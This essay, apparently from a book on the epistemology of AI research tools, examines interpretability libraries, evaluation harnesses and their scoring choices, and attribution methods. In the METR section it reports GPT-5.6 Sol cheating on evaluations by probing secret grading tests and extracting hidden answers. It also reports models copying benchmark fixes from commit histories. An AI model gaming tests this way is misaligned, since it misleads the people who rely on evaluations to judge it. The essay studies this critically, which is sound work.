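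On objectivity, libraries have an advantage over many instruments because their output can be compared with an exact answer, the number that the original model computed. The developers of TransformerLens compare each adapter's output with that of Hugging Face's version of the model. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) go further in *INTERPRETO*. They test their library, which wraps NNsight and explains a model's predictions, on small models that they built by hand, so they know the correct explanation in advance. This is calibration in the strict sense, but it is possible only because they made the models themselves. It shows less about the library's accuracy on large trained models, for which nobody knows the correct explanation.

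Longevity is the weakest of the five. TransformerLens began in 2022, and by April 2026 its maintainers had replaced its central design and were planning to remove the old one in the next major version. When CircuitKIT was described in July 2026, three months after the new design came out, it was still built on the 2.x series, and support for version 3 was yet to come. Dumas warns that nnterp's access to attention probabilities may break if Hugging Face renames a single variable.

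Baird answered that engineers can estimate how long a machine will last before it wears out. This is hard to do for a library, because a change to Hugging Face's code can break it at any time, however well it has run until then. Maintainers can limit the disruption. TransformerLens accepts the old names as well as the new ones for now, and nnterp warns about untested versions, so users know when they can no longer rely on earlier tests.

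### Which of the four claims it supports

An interpretability library clearly helps people gain knowledge, as the study of the network that did clock arithmetic showed. It also records, almost as clearly, what its makers knew and could state. An adapter is a list of facts about how a model's code is organised, such as that GPT-2's layers are at `transformer.h`. Unlike a spectrometer, such a list can be false, and it can become false when Hugging Face changes its code. The code in nnterp that accepts either a packet or a grid likewise records something Dumas learned about the transformers library.

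The claim that a library holds know-how nobody has put into words is weaker. A competent programmer could learn a good deal from TransformerLens's code that its documentation leaves out, such as the order in which to compare two versions of a layer when they disagree. But the developers write a lot down. Larson explains why rewriting the models failed, and the contributors' guidance covers how to tell a bug from rounding error. Larson is also working on a tool that would have Claude draft the adapter for a new model from its Hugging Face identifier. If it works, that would suggest that writing a single adapter takes little new knowledge, and that most of what the developers worked out is in the common scheme that lets one experiment run on 48 architectures.

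Baird had to claim that the object itself is knowledge because Davenport couldn't say what he understood. Dumas could say what he learned from building nnterp, and his paper reports that a library can use the same names for the parts of every model without rewriting any of the models. A reviewer can test this by loading the models, and credit him for it, without deciding whether nnterp is itself knowledge.

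## What knowledge is there in an evaluation harness?

TransformerLens can be checked against the original model, but there is no exact answer to check an evaluation harness's scores against. If a model gets 62.7% on a set of puzzles, nobody can look up what it should have scored. The harness's builders have to decide what a score will mean, and they write most of those decisions into the code.

### How Inspect turns behaviour into a score

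The Sally-Anne test needs only a dataset, a solver and a scorer, because the model answers each question once. Many safety evaluations instead study what a model does when it can act over many steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* for Inspect includes an exercise called Capture the Flag, in which the model runs commands on a Linux computer to find a hidden piece of text, the flag.

A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, which is code that lets it act. Inspect's built-in scaffold, `react()`, gives the model the challenge and a set of tools. When the model replies with a command, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the conversation and prompts the model for its next step. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. The tutorial's version allows up to three submitted answers and 30 messages in the conversation.

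Both numbers affect what the final score means. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of finding the flag each time it tries, and the tries are independent. With one attempt, it will solve about 40% of such challenges. With three, it fails only if all three go wrong:

1 − (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 1 − 0.216 = 78.4%

Two papers could accurately report scores of 40% and 78% for the same model. The message limit also affects the score, because a model that works carefully in small steps may run out of messages just before solving a challenge.

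The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that UK AISI's *Sandboxing* recommends for any tool that runs code of the model's choosing. Inspect stays outside and sends the commands in. The sandbox protects the researcher's computer, but its contents also affect the measurement, because a model that finds a fix there and copies it can pass the test without showing that it can repair software. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro after it found that some models were copying the solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to their code.

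The scorer for Capture the Flag only checks whether the flag appears in the submitted answer. Other scorers involve more judgement. In the tutorial's mathematics example, the scorer uses a language model to judge whether expressions such as 2x + 3 and 3 + 2x are equivalent. If a reply has no line beginning "ANSWER:", the scorer marks it wrong without checking the mathematics. In another example, a model asked for the capital of Australia can request a hint, which is that the city starts with C and isn't Sydney or Melbourne. A model that answers "Canberra" after the hint gets the same mark as one that didn't need it. When a language model does the marking, Inspect's default is to have the model under test mark its own answers.

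Finally, Inspect writes a log. UK AISI's *Log Files* lists its contents, which include the solvers and settings, and each question with the model's output, the target answer and the score. If a researcher reads a transcript and corrects a score by hand, Inspect records the change. Another researcher with the log can see that the model had three attempts, even if the published paper doesn't mention it.

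### Adding or averaging

Some harnesses calculate the probability the model assigns to each option in a multiple-choice question and treat the most probable one as its choice, instead of asking it to write an answer. The builder still has to decide how to compare a short option with a long one, even though this method sounds more objective than marking a written reply.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the ones before. Programmers usually work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the answer.

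Suppose option A is a single token with a log-probability of −4. Option B has three tokens, with log-probabilities of −5, −0.5 and −0.5. A harness can compare the totals or the averages per token:

- Total: A = −4, and B = −5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −6. A is higher.
- Average: A = −4 ÷ 1 = −4, and B = −6 ÷ 3 = −2. B is higher.

If B is the correct answer, the model gets the question wrong under one rule and right under the other, although its probabilities are the same.

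Either rule can be defended. The total corresponds to the probability that the model would write exactly that answer, which is about 1.8% for A and 0.25% for B. But every extra token lowers the total, so the rule favours short answers. Averaging removes this penalty but can overcorrect. B's first token is less probable than A's only token, but B scores higher on average because its last two tokens are easy to predict after the first, as "Francisco" is after "San". A model's average can therefore be high for an answer that it would rarely start to write.

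Inspect's multiple-choice solver avoids the problem by showing the model all the options and asking for a letter. The order of the options might affect the model's choice, so the tutorial's example shuffles them with a fixed random seed so that other researchers get the same order.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra through two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

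The harnesses differ in what the model can carry from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, it carries forward notes that it has chosen to keep. With the Provider Adapter, it keeps the reasoning from its earlier moves, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and a feature called compaction manages long conversations. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did before each reply:

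| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness affects what a researcher would conclude about a model, as well as the headline score. A researcher who used only the Standard harness would conclude that Astra's success on these games depends heavily on how much it reasons. With the Provider Adapter, the lowest and highest scores are only about three points apart, so she would conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters. Each conclusion is true only of Astra under the harness she used.

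ARC Prize now reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it is the one to use for comparing models. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. News reports soon mixed the two. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, used scores from different harnesses. TNW, a technology news site, admits that it printed the comparison too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

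It is less clear which harness is fairer for comparing Astra with people. ARC Prize compared the number of actions Astra needed to finish each level with the median for the people who had finished it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels, a figure that OpenAI quoted when it launched the model. A person playing the game remembers why she made her last move, so keeping the model's reasoning may make the comparison fairer. ARC Prize also tried a harness in which Astra could write and run its own programs, but it describes those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human players had no such help.

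### Three ways to count cheating

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures a model's time horizon. It gives the model a set of software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

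METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Each rule has a weakness. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Excluding cheating attempts overstates its ability if it cheats mainly on tasks that are too hard for it. Excluding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for software work it didn't do.

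METR says that none of the three is a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. METR also had to get OpenAI's approval before publishing, though it says this didn't change its conclusions.

All three rules depend on spotting the cheating. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. The 11.3-hour figure therefore depends on the reviewers' judgement as well as the tasks. METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

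### A mistake in the curve

METR needs a statistical model to get from passes and failures to a time horizon. If t is how long a task takes a person, it calculates a model's chance of success, p, as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h, the part in brackets is zero, and σ(0) is one half. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's program fits h and β to the results.

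Until 3 March 2026, the program also included a penalty that grew with β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. METR (2026) explained the effect in a note later that month. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

A shallow curve inflates the result. As a simplified example, suppose the data establish that a model succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks. Rearranging the formula gives h = 3 × 4^(1/β). If β is 1, the time horizon is 12 hours. If a penalty lowers β to 0.8, the time horizon becomes 17 hours, though the model's results are the same. More results from long tasks would correct the error, but METR has few long tasks and none over 30 hours.

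The same note describes a stranger effect, in which a strictly better record produced a lower score. Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest time horizon, occasionally failed very easy tasks. When the author altered the data so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the curve was steeper and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

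METR corrected the penalty, but other reasonable choices also change the result. Opus 4.6's time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 depending on the curve used, and leaving out the publicly available tasks cut it from just under 12 hours to just over 7. The author thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. The task lengths are also uncertain. When METR (2026) introduced its current set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The same month, one of the measure's creators complained in a note on its limitations (METR, 2026) that many people overstate its precision.

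### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each based on a real fault that programmers have already fixed in an open-source project. The model gets the original report of the fault and the code as it was before the fix, and has to correct the code. It doesn't see the tests used to grade its changes, which come from the original fix.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 after expert programmers had reviewed 1,699 problems, with three reviewers for each, and removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the reviewers missed many faults. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

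In one problem, the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmers had added. The description never mentions that name, so a model that fixes the fault correctly but names its function something else fails. In another, the original fix dealt with three faults in the same function, and the tests check all three although the description covers only one.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with, where unfair tests are most likely. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. OpenAI also found the opposite error. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. On one, the model's reasoning included a memorized detail of the real fix from the project's release notes. All the models OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions word for word, so these were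 probably in their training data.

OpenAI recommended that people use SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later audited that benchmark as well and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated check followed by further review found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a separate group of engineers found 249. The two reviews sometimes disagreed about what was wrong. The engineers were more than twice as likely to say that a task's main fault was tests that let incomplete work pass.

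Those lenient tests help explain the high scores on SWE-Bench Pro, where models' pass rates had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones, amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. It may have done so with incomplete work, by guessing what the tests required, or by remembering the original fix. The score doesn't show how much of each there was.

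OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in showing that faulty tests caused some of their failures. But it also reported that its own models had an unfair advantage on one benchmark, and it withdrew support from another where scores had been rising quickly. Anyone can check the two examples of unfair tests, because the projects' code is public.

### Rules or findings?

A critic could accept all of this and still say that a harness contains rules, and that making up a rule adds nothing to knowledge. Football leagues used to give two points for a win and now give three. The change can alter who finishes first, but nobody discovered that a win is worth three points. Similarly, nobody discovered that a model should get three attempts at Capture the Flag, or that it should play ARC-AGI-3 from its own notes. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to support the critic particularly well, because METR got all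 three time horizons by counting the same set of runs in different ways.

This is right about some of the choices in a harness. No experiment will show which harness ARC Prize ought to use, however much Astra's two scores differ, because that depends on what somebody wants to know. How to treat cheating also depends partly on the question. Someone who wants to know how much software work Sol can do should not count a stolen answer as a success, but someone who worries about what a model will do to reach its target might be more interested in how often the theft works.

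But a league table is meant to measure only the league's results, whereas a score on SWE-bench Verified is supposed to show whether a model can repair software. Once the builders have settled on that purpose, it is a matter of fact whether their rules serve it. A test that requires the name `get_annotation` rejects correct repairs that use another name, whatever its writers intended. The experts who reviewed the problems in 2024 were looking for this kind of fault and believed they had removed it. Further investigation showed that they had missed some cases, a mistake they couldn't have made if the rules were pure convention.

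METR tested the choice of curve, which can also look like a convention. In its March note, it left out each group of similar tasks in turn, fitted each type of curve to the remaining results, and used it to predict how the model would do on the missing group. METR had been allowing β to differ from one AI model to another, but predictions were best when all of them shared the same β. Several other curves did nearly as well, so the test doesn't single out one correct method. It does show that estimating a separate β for each model probably added more noise than information, which nobody could have settled by agreement.

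Finding out how much a free choice matters is also a discovery. ARC Prize could pick either harness, but it had to run both to learn that Astra's scores differed by 36 points at the same reasoning effort. METR's progress report for February (2026) lists a study of how scaffolds affect time horizons among METR's published research. NeurIPS (2026), a major machine learning conference, likewise accepts papers that show how different assumptions change an evaluation's results.

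### What is in the code, and what is in the write-up

This reply is a better defense of studying harnesses than of the harnesses themselves. OpenAI's findings about SWE-bench Verified are stated in an article that a reader can understand without running the benchmark. People used the benchmark for well over a year with these faults. If the knowledge were in the code, they would have had it all that time.

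A harness helps people gain knowledge, and it also records things its makers could state. A paper might report only that a model scored 78%, while the Inspect task behind it specifies that the model had three attempts, 30 messages, a command line and Python. A reader can see from these details what the model had to do to succeed, and another researcher can change any of them and run the evaluation again. Such details are much easier to read from a harness than from the Dow spectrometer.

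However, the code usually records a choice without the reason for it. For example, METR's programmers corrected the faulty penalty by changing a setting from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter and was simpler than deleting it. A stranger reading the corrected code might wonder why it includes a penalty with no practical effect. She would need the note to learn that the penalty once inflated the time horizons of the strongest models, and how.

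There is less support for the claim that a harness holds know-how nobody has put into words. Some practical lessons do end up in the code. UK AISI fixed a fault in Inspect that let a model's commands go unrecorded in the transcript, and every user benefits without having to discover the fault. But Inspect's list of changes describes the fix in a line, so somebody has put that lesson into words. Much of the remaining know-how belongs to the people who run the evaluations. METR's staff try out a new model on a small set of tasks, choose a scaffold and adjust it until the model stops failing for irrelevant reasons. They don't do all of this by following a rule in the software, so someone who downloaded the code wouldn't get their judgement.

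Other researchers can pick up some of this skill by trying to reproduce a known result. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes checking its set-up by reproducing the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. While doing so, the Center's staff found faults in Harbor, the harness they were using, and contributed fixes. Agreement with OpenAI's score showed that the two set-ups worked alike, but not that either was correct, since both used the same broken tasks. Showing that would take calibration against answers known in some other way.

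Harnesses add nothing to Baird's case that an instrument is itself knowledge, on a par with a theory. He judges instruments by whether they function dependably, and ARC Prize's two harnesses may be equally dependable. A reader can't use that standard to determine which of the two scores is relevant to her question, or to learn that comparing them is meaningless.

A reviewer can usually tell a rule from a finding easily. A researcher who sets `attempts=3` because the tutorial did has made a choice and recorded it. If she runs the evaluation with one, three and ten attempts and finds that two models swap ranks, she has learned something about the measurement that other people can use, and she deserves credit for it even if she never releases any code.

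## Can an attribution tool be knowledge if its answers are hard to check?

Researchers use a harness to find out how well a model does, and an attribution tool to find out why it gave a particular output. Some attribution tools trace the steps inside the model that led from the prompt to the output, and others identify the training texts that led the model to answer that way. Answers about training texts are much easier to check than answers about internal steps.

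### Drawing an attribution graph

Besides attention heads, each layer of a language model usually contains a block of artificial neurons, which processes each word separately. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a researcher learns little from a list of the active ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace the neurons with a more readable second network, called a transcoder, which they train to produce the same output from the same input. The training penalises the transcoder for using many of its units, called features, at once. Only about a hundred of its millions of features are active at any one word, and a person can label many of them.

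The replacement model is the original model with a transcoder in place of its neurons. The graph for a prompt runs from the prompt's words, through the active features, to the likely next words. The size of each link, or edge, is the source's activation multiplied by a weight.

Suppose two features feed a third, which responds to basketball. One responds to Michael Jordan and has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5. The other responds to football and has an activation of 1 and a weight of −0.3. The transcoder copies the neurons imperfectly, and what it missed adds another 0.2:

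(2 × 0.5) + (1 × −0.3) + 0.2 = 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9

The graph shows edges of 1.0, −0.3 and 0.2 into the basketball feature, which becomes active if their total, 0.9, is above its threshold. The 0.2 comes from an error node, which has no label and no edges leading into it. It means that something in the original model added 0.2 to the feature's input and the tool cannot account for it. Few instruments have anything like this. The dial on Dow's spectrometer gave a percentage for calcium but no figure for light that the engineers couldn't explain.

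The error term also makes the sum correct even if the transcoder has learned nothing, in which case the error would be 0.9. A user therefore has to check how much of a graph comes from error nodes. In the example, the share is 0.2 out of 1.5, ignoring signs, or about 13%. For a real prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues could trace about 61% of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt. The rest began at error nodes.

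They also tested how often the replacement model, without any correction for its errors, predicts the same next word as the original. Their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model has 10 million features, and its predictions matched on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model completes correctly, and left out the easy ones, where it is at least 80% confident. A 50% match is far better than chance, given the number of possible next words, but the readable replacement model still predicted a different word on half of these prompts.

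The software therefore corrects the replacement model before drawing a graph. It adds the errors back as fixed amounts and holds attention at the values it had in the original model. These corrections force the output to match the original model's exactly for that prompt. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the two models work in the same way, since two formulas can agree at one point and differ everywhere else.

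Hanna and colleagues made the method available to people outside Anthropic through circuit-tracer, which works on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The user supplies a prompt, a model and a set of transcoders already trained for that model. The program builds a graph by tracing back from up to ten of the most likely next words, then removes the parts with little influence. The user labels the remaining features and groups similar ones.

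### What the graphs miss

Sometimes the tool's failure is obvious. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. They couldn't trace the source of the refusal because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

Other failures are harder to notice. When an induction head completes "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer and leaves "Aunt" out. The software holds attention fixed, so a graph can show that information moved but not why. Nothing in the graph marks the gap, so someone unfamiliar with induction heads could take it for a complete explanation.

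A more readable attribution graph may be less accurate. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer shows a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Ameisen and colleagues prefer a transcoder whose features can write to all later layers. It merges the whole chain into features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to follow. However, the longer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other. The shorter graph omits this interaction, so it is wrong if the interaction occurs in the original model.

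### Tracing an answer to its training data

Influence functions are the best-known way of linking an output to training examples. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to find out how much one observation affects an estimate, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to modern machine learning. They estimate how a model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more, without training the model again:

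I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is the training example and θ is the model's settings after training. L(z, θ) is the loss, which measures how badly the model fits z, and ∇L is how the loss changes with each setting. The output to be explained is f, and ∇f is how f changes with each setting. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the settings change. When H is large, even a small change in the settings raises the average loss a lot, so one example can't shift them far.

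I(z) is the rate at which the output changes as the weight on z increases. With n examples, removing z should change the output by about −I(z)/n.

Suppose nine temperature sensors read 20 degrees and a tenth reads 30. A model has one setting, θ, and its loss on each reading is half the squared difference between θ and that reading. Training sets θ to the average, 21. H is 1, and ∇L for the hot sensor is 21 − 30 = −9. The model's output is θ itself, so ∇f is 1 and I(z) is 9. The formula predicts that removing the hot sensor will change the average by −9/10, or −0.9.

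Anyone can check this by averaging the other nine readings, which gives 20, so the true change is −1. The formula is off by a tenth because it treats the removal as a tiny adjustment, and one reading in ten isn't tiny. With 99 sensors at 20 and one at 30, it predicts −0.099 and the true change is −0.1.

Retraining without an example serves the same purpose for a neural network. Koh and Liang did this for small image classifiers and found that the predicted and actual changes agreed well. The check is difficult for larger networks. Training starts from random settings, so two runs on identical data differ, and the difference can be bigger than the effect of removing one example. To get around this, researchers average many runs or remove many examples together.

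*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that for neural networks, influence function estimates often match retraining poorly. They are much closer to how the trained model would change if it were adjusted to fit one example less well while staying near its present settings and predictions. The tool was reasonably good, but people had misunderstood what it measured, and they found out by comparing its estimates with retraining.

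For the largest models, the comparison takes too much computation to run. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. A full Hessian for a model of that size would have more than 10²¹ entries, so they approximated it. They checked the approximation on much smaller models, against the quantity that Bae and colleagues had identified. Anyone who uses the results for the large models has to trust that the approximation stays accurate as models get larger.

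### Calibration without a reference

Calibration means checking an instrument against something whose value is known independently. Dow's engineers could compare the spectrometer with a chemical analysis of the same metal, which didn't depend on photomultiplier tubes. For influence functions, retraining provides this check, at least on small models. Attribution graphs have no comparable check, because nobody has an independent list of the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to finish a sentence.

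Researchers can still calibrate some parts of the tool. The transcoder has to reproduce the output of the original neurons, which researchers can record exactly. Measured against that output, the error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

The labels on the features are harder to check, but arithmetic is an exception, because there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues ran all of them and found that they had mislabelled features. They had thought, based on examples from ordinary text, that one feature responded to sums ending in 5. It responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so it should not respond to 7 + 8. They couldn't have run every possible harmful request this way, and they expect their labels to be worse for those requests.

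Saunderson tested his photomultiplier tubes by moving a constant light across the cathode. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies a similar test to sentences, changing the words while keeping the meaning roughly constant. In its opening example, the leading features for a request concern growing a pathogen. After a slight paraphrase, they concern workplace culture, and a safety reviewer who relied on those features would let the request through.

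These figures describe bad cases, because the researchers looked for the changes that did the most damage. Replacing a single word with a synonym could leave only about 11 of the 20 strongest features in place for one tool on GPT-2, and about 18 for another. Saunderson could blame the tube because he knew that the lamp was steady, but here the language model also changed its predicted next word for 21% of these one-word changes, so some of the instability probably comes from the model.

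### Good scores from random networks

Another way to test a tool is to use it where there should be little to find. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image-recognition network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's settings with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. Some methods gave clearly different maps, as they should. Others, including guided backpropagation, gave maps that looked almost the same, with the outline of the object still visible. These methods were largely picking out edges, and people had found the results convincing because objects have edges.

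In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia family of language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random parameters. Sparse autoencoders are close relatives of transcoders, but they learn to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of features, while transcoders learn to predict the neurons' output from their input.

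The researchers then used a language model to describe each feature from examples of text that activated it. To test a description, they marked words in new text and asked the language model to judge, from the description alone, whether the marks were in the right places. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. When the researchers fed the model fresh random numbers in place of each word, scores dropped to about chance, so the test could detect a complete absence of structure.

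The descriptions of features from random networks weren't false. Many of these features respond to one particular word, so "responds to the word X" describes them accurately. A network with random settings still passes on information about which word it received, so a high score doesn't show that the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues counted how many different words activate each feature and found a difference that the usual scores don't capture. In trained models, features in later layers respond to a wider range of words, as features for abstract concepts should, but in random models they don't.

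Their result concerns the evidence people offer for autoencoders, and they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They report that the gap between trained and random versions was wider for small models, and they cite work on chess-playing networks in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in the trained network than in a random one. This kind of evidence matters to attribution graphs too, because users label the features in a graph from the same kind of examples. Hanna and colleagues say that how best to evaluate such labels is still an open question.

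Randomising the tool instead of the model gives a similar result. Each feature in an autoencoder has a direction, the pattern it adds to the activations when active, and the autoencoder is supposed to discover these directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed the directions at random or let them move only a little from a random start, then trained the rest of the autoencoder as usual on a trained language model. These versions scored 0.87 for how well tools could describe the features, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of making targeted changes to what the model recalls, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

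The versions that did best weren't completely random, since their directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees. But in thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so a direction that can turn only 37 degrees is unlikely to reach any particular concept. If the standard scores measured whether the autoencoder had found the model's own concepts, fully trained autoencoders should have scored much higher.

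### Testing a graph on the model itself

Besides scoring an attribution graph, a researcher can test it by changing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the result agrees with the graph. The graph therefore makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong, unlike a saliency map that people judge by eye.

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku works out 36 + 59. According to their attribution graph, one path finds the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the rough size of the sum, and the model combines them to get 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. That looks like the last digit of 9 + 9 with the rough size unchanged, which fits the graph well. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The two experiments support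 separate paths but not any exact account of how the last digit changes.

The researchers removed every feature in turn across 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. A broader test of the corrected replacement model was less encouraging. When they disturbed it and the original model in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew over later layers.

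Some of these experiments are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a graph shows feature A raising B, B raising C, and C raising the chance of a word. Suppressing A will almost certainly lower B, because the experiment changes B's direct input and holds attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the real test is whether C and the word also respond. They also chose the range of layers that gave the strongest effect, and often had to push features well below zero to get a clear result. These choices make it easier to confirm a graph in outline, but they don't make the graph certain, as the answer 91 shows.

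Nikankin and colleagues had studied arithmetic in language models through the original neurons, without a transcoder, and found a similar mixture of rough estimates and last-digit rules. Hacking trusted microscopes partly because different kinds showed the same dots in the same cells. Similarly, the agreement between neurons and transcoders is a reason to believe in the separate paths for addition, but it doesn't support other graphs that nobody has checked this way.

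### Building the answer in first

If nobody knows the right answer for a real model, researchers can make an artificial case where they know it. Poché and colleagues did this when they built small models by hand to test their library. Korznikov and colleagues did it without a language model. They invented 3,200 features, mixed about 20 at a time into lists of 100 numbers, and tested whether four designs of autoencoder could recover the features from the lists.

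In the easier version, every feature was equally common. One design, called TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. Another recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, although it reproduced about two thirds of the variation in the data, which would normally be considered a fairly good result. In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered between 7% and 9%, largely the most common ones. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation, so that score could not be used to tell which design had found the features.

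Heap and colleagues, however, recovered the features in artificial data almost perfectly with a suitable setting. Korznikov and colleagues say that earlier tests were too easy because they used only about twice as many features as dimensions, while their own used 32 times as many. Nobody can say for certain which version is closer to a real language model, because both assume that activations are sums of a few features at a time, and people built the tools partly to find out whether real activations are like that.

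Physicists had a similar argument about gravitational waves. From 1969 Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large aluminium bars, but other groups found nothing. His critics calibrated their detectors with pulses of known energy, and their analysis picked up these pulses better than his did. Weber replied that real waves might produce a signal of a different shape. The sociologist Harry Collins saw this as an example of the "experimenters' regress": to know whether a detector works, we need to know what it should detect, and to know that, we need a working detector. Most physicists sided with the critics, who had also run Weber's own analysis on their data and still found nothing. Artificial pulses couldn't prove what a real wave looks like, but anyone defending a method that missed them had to explain why. The same applies to an autoencoder that finds 3 features out of 3,200.

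Ladner and Althoff offer a remedy that needs no artificial data. For a given sentence, they calculate a limit on how far the stand-in's output can differ from the original's under any combination of synonyms. Retraining an autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 to reduce this limit lowered it by about 90%. Even so, they could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 leading features that they would survive the synonyms. The method shows how closely the stand-in's numbers follow the model's, but not whether a label such as "pathogen" is right.

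### Dependable without being connected

Circuit-tracer has a function in Baird's thin sense, because the same prompt, model and transcoder give the same graph, apart from rounding. But like the distorted scanner display, such tools can be dependable without showing anything about what a network has learned. An autoencoder dependably turns the activations of a random network into features that are easy to describe, just as guided backpropagation drew the outlines of objects.

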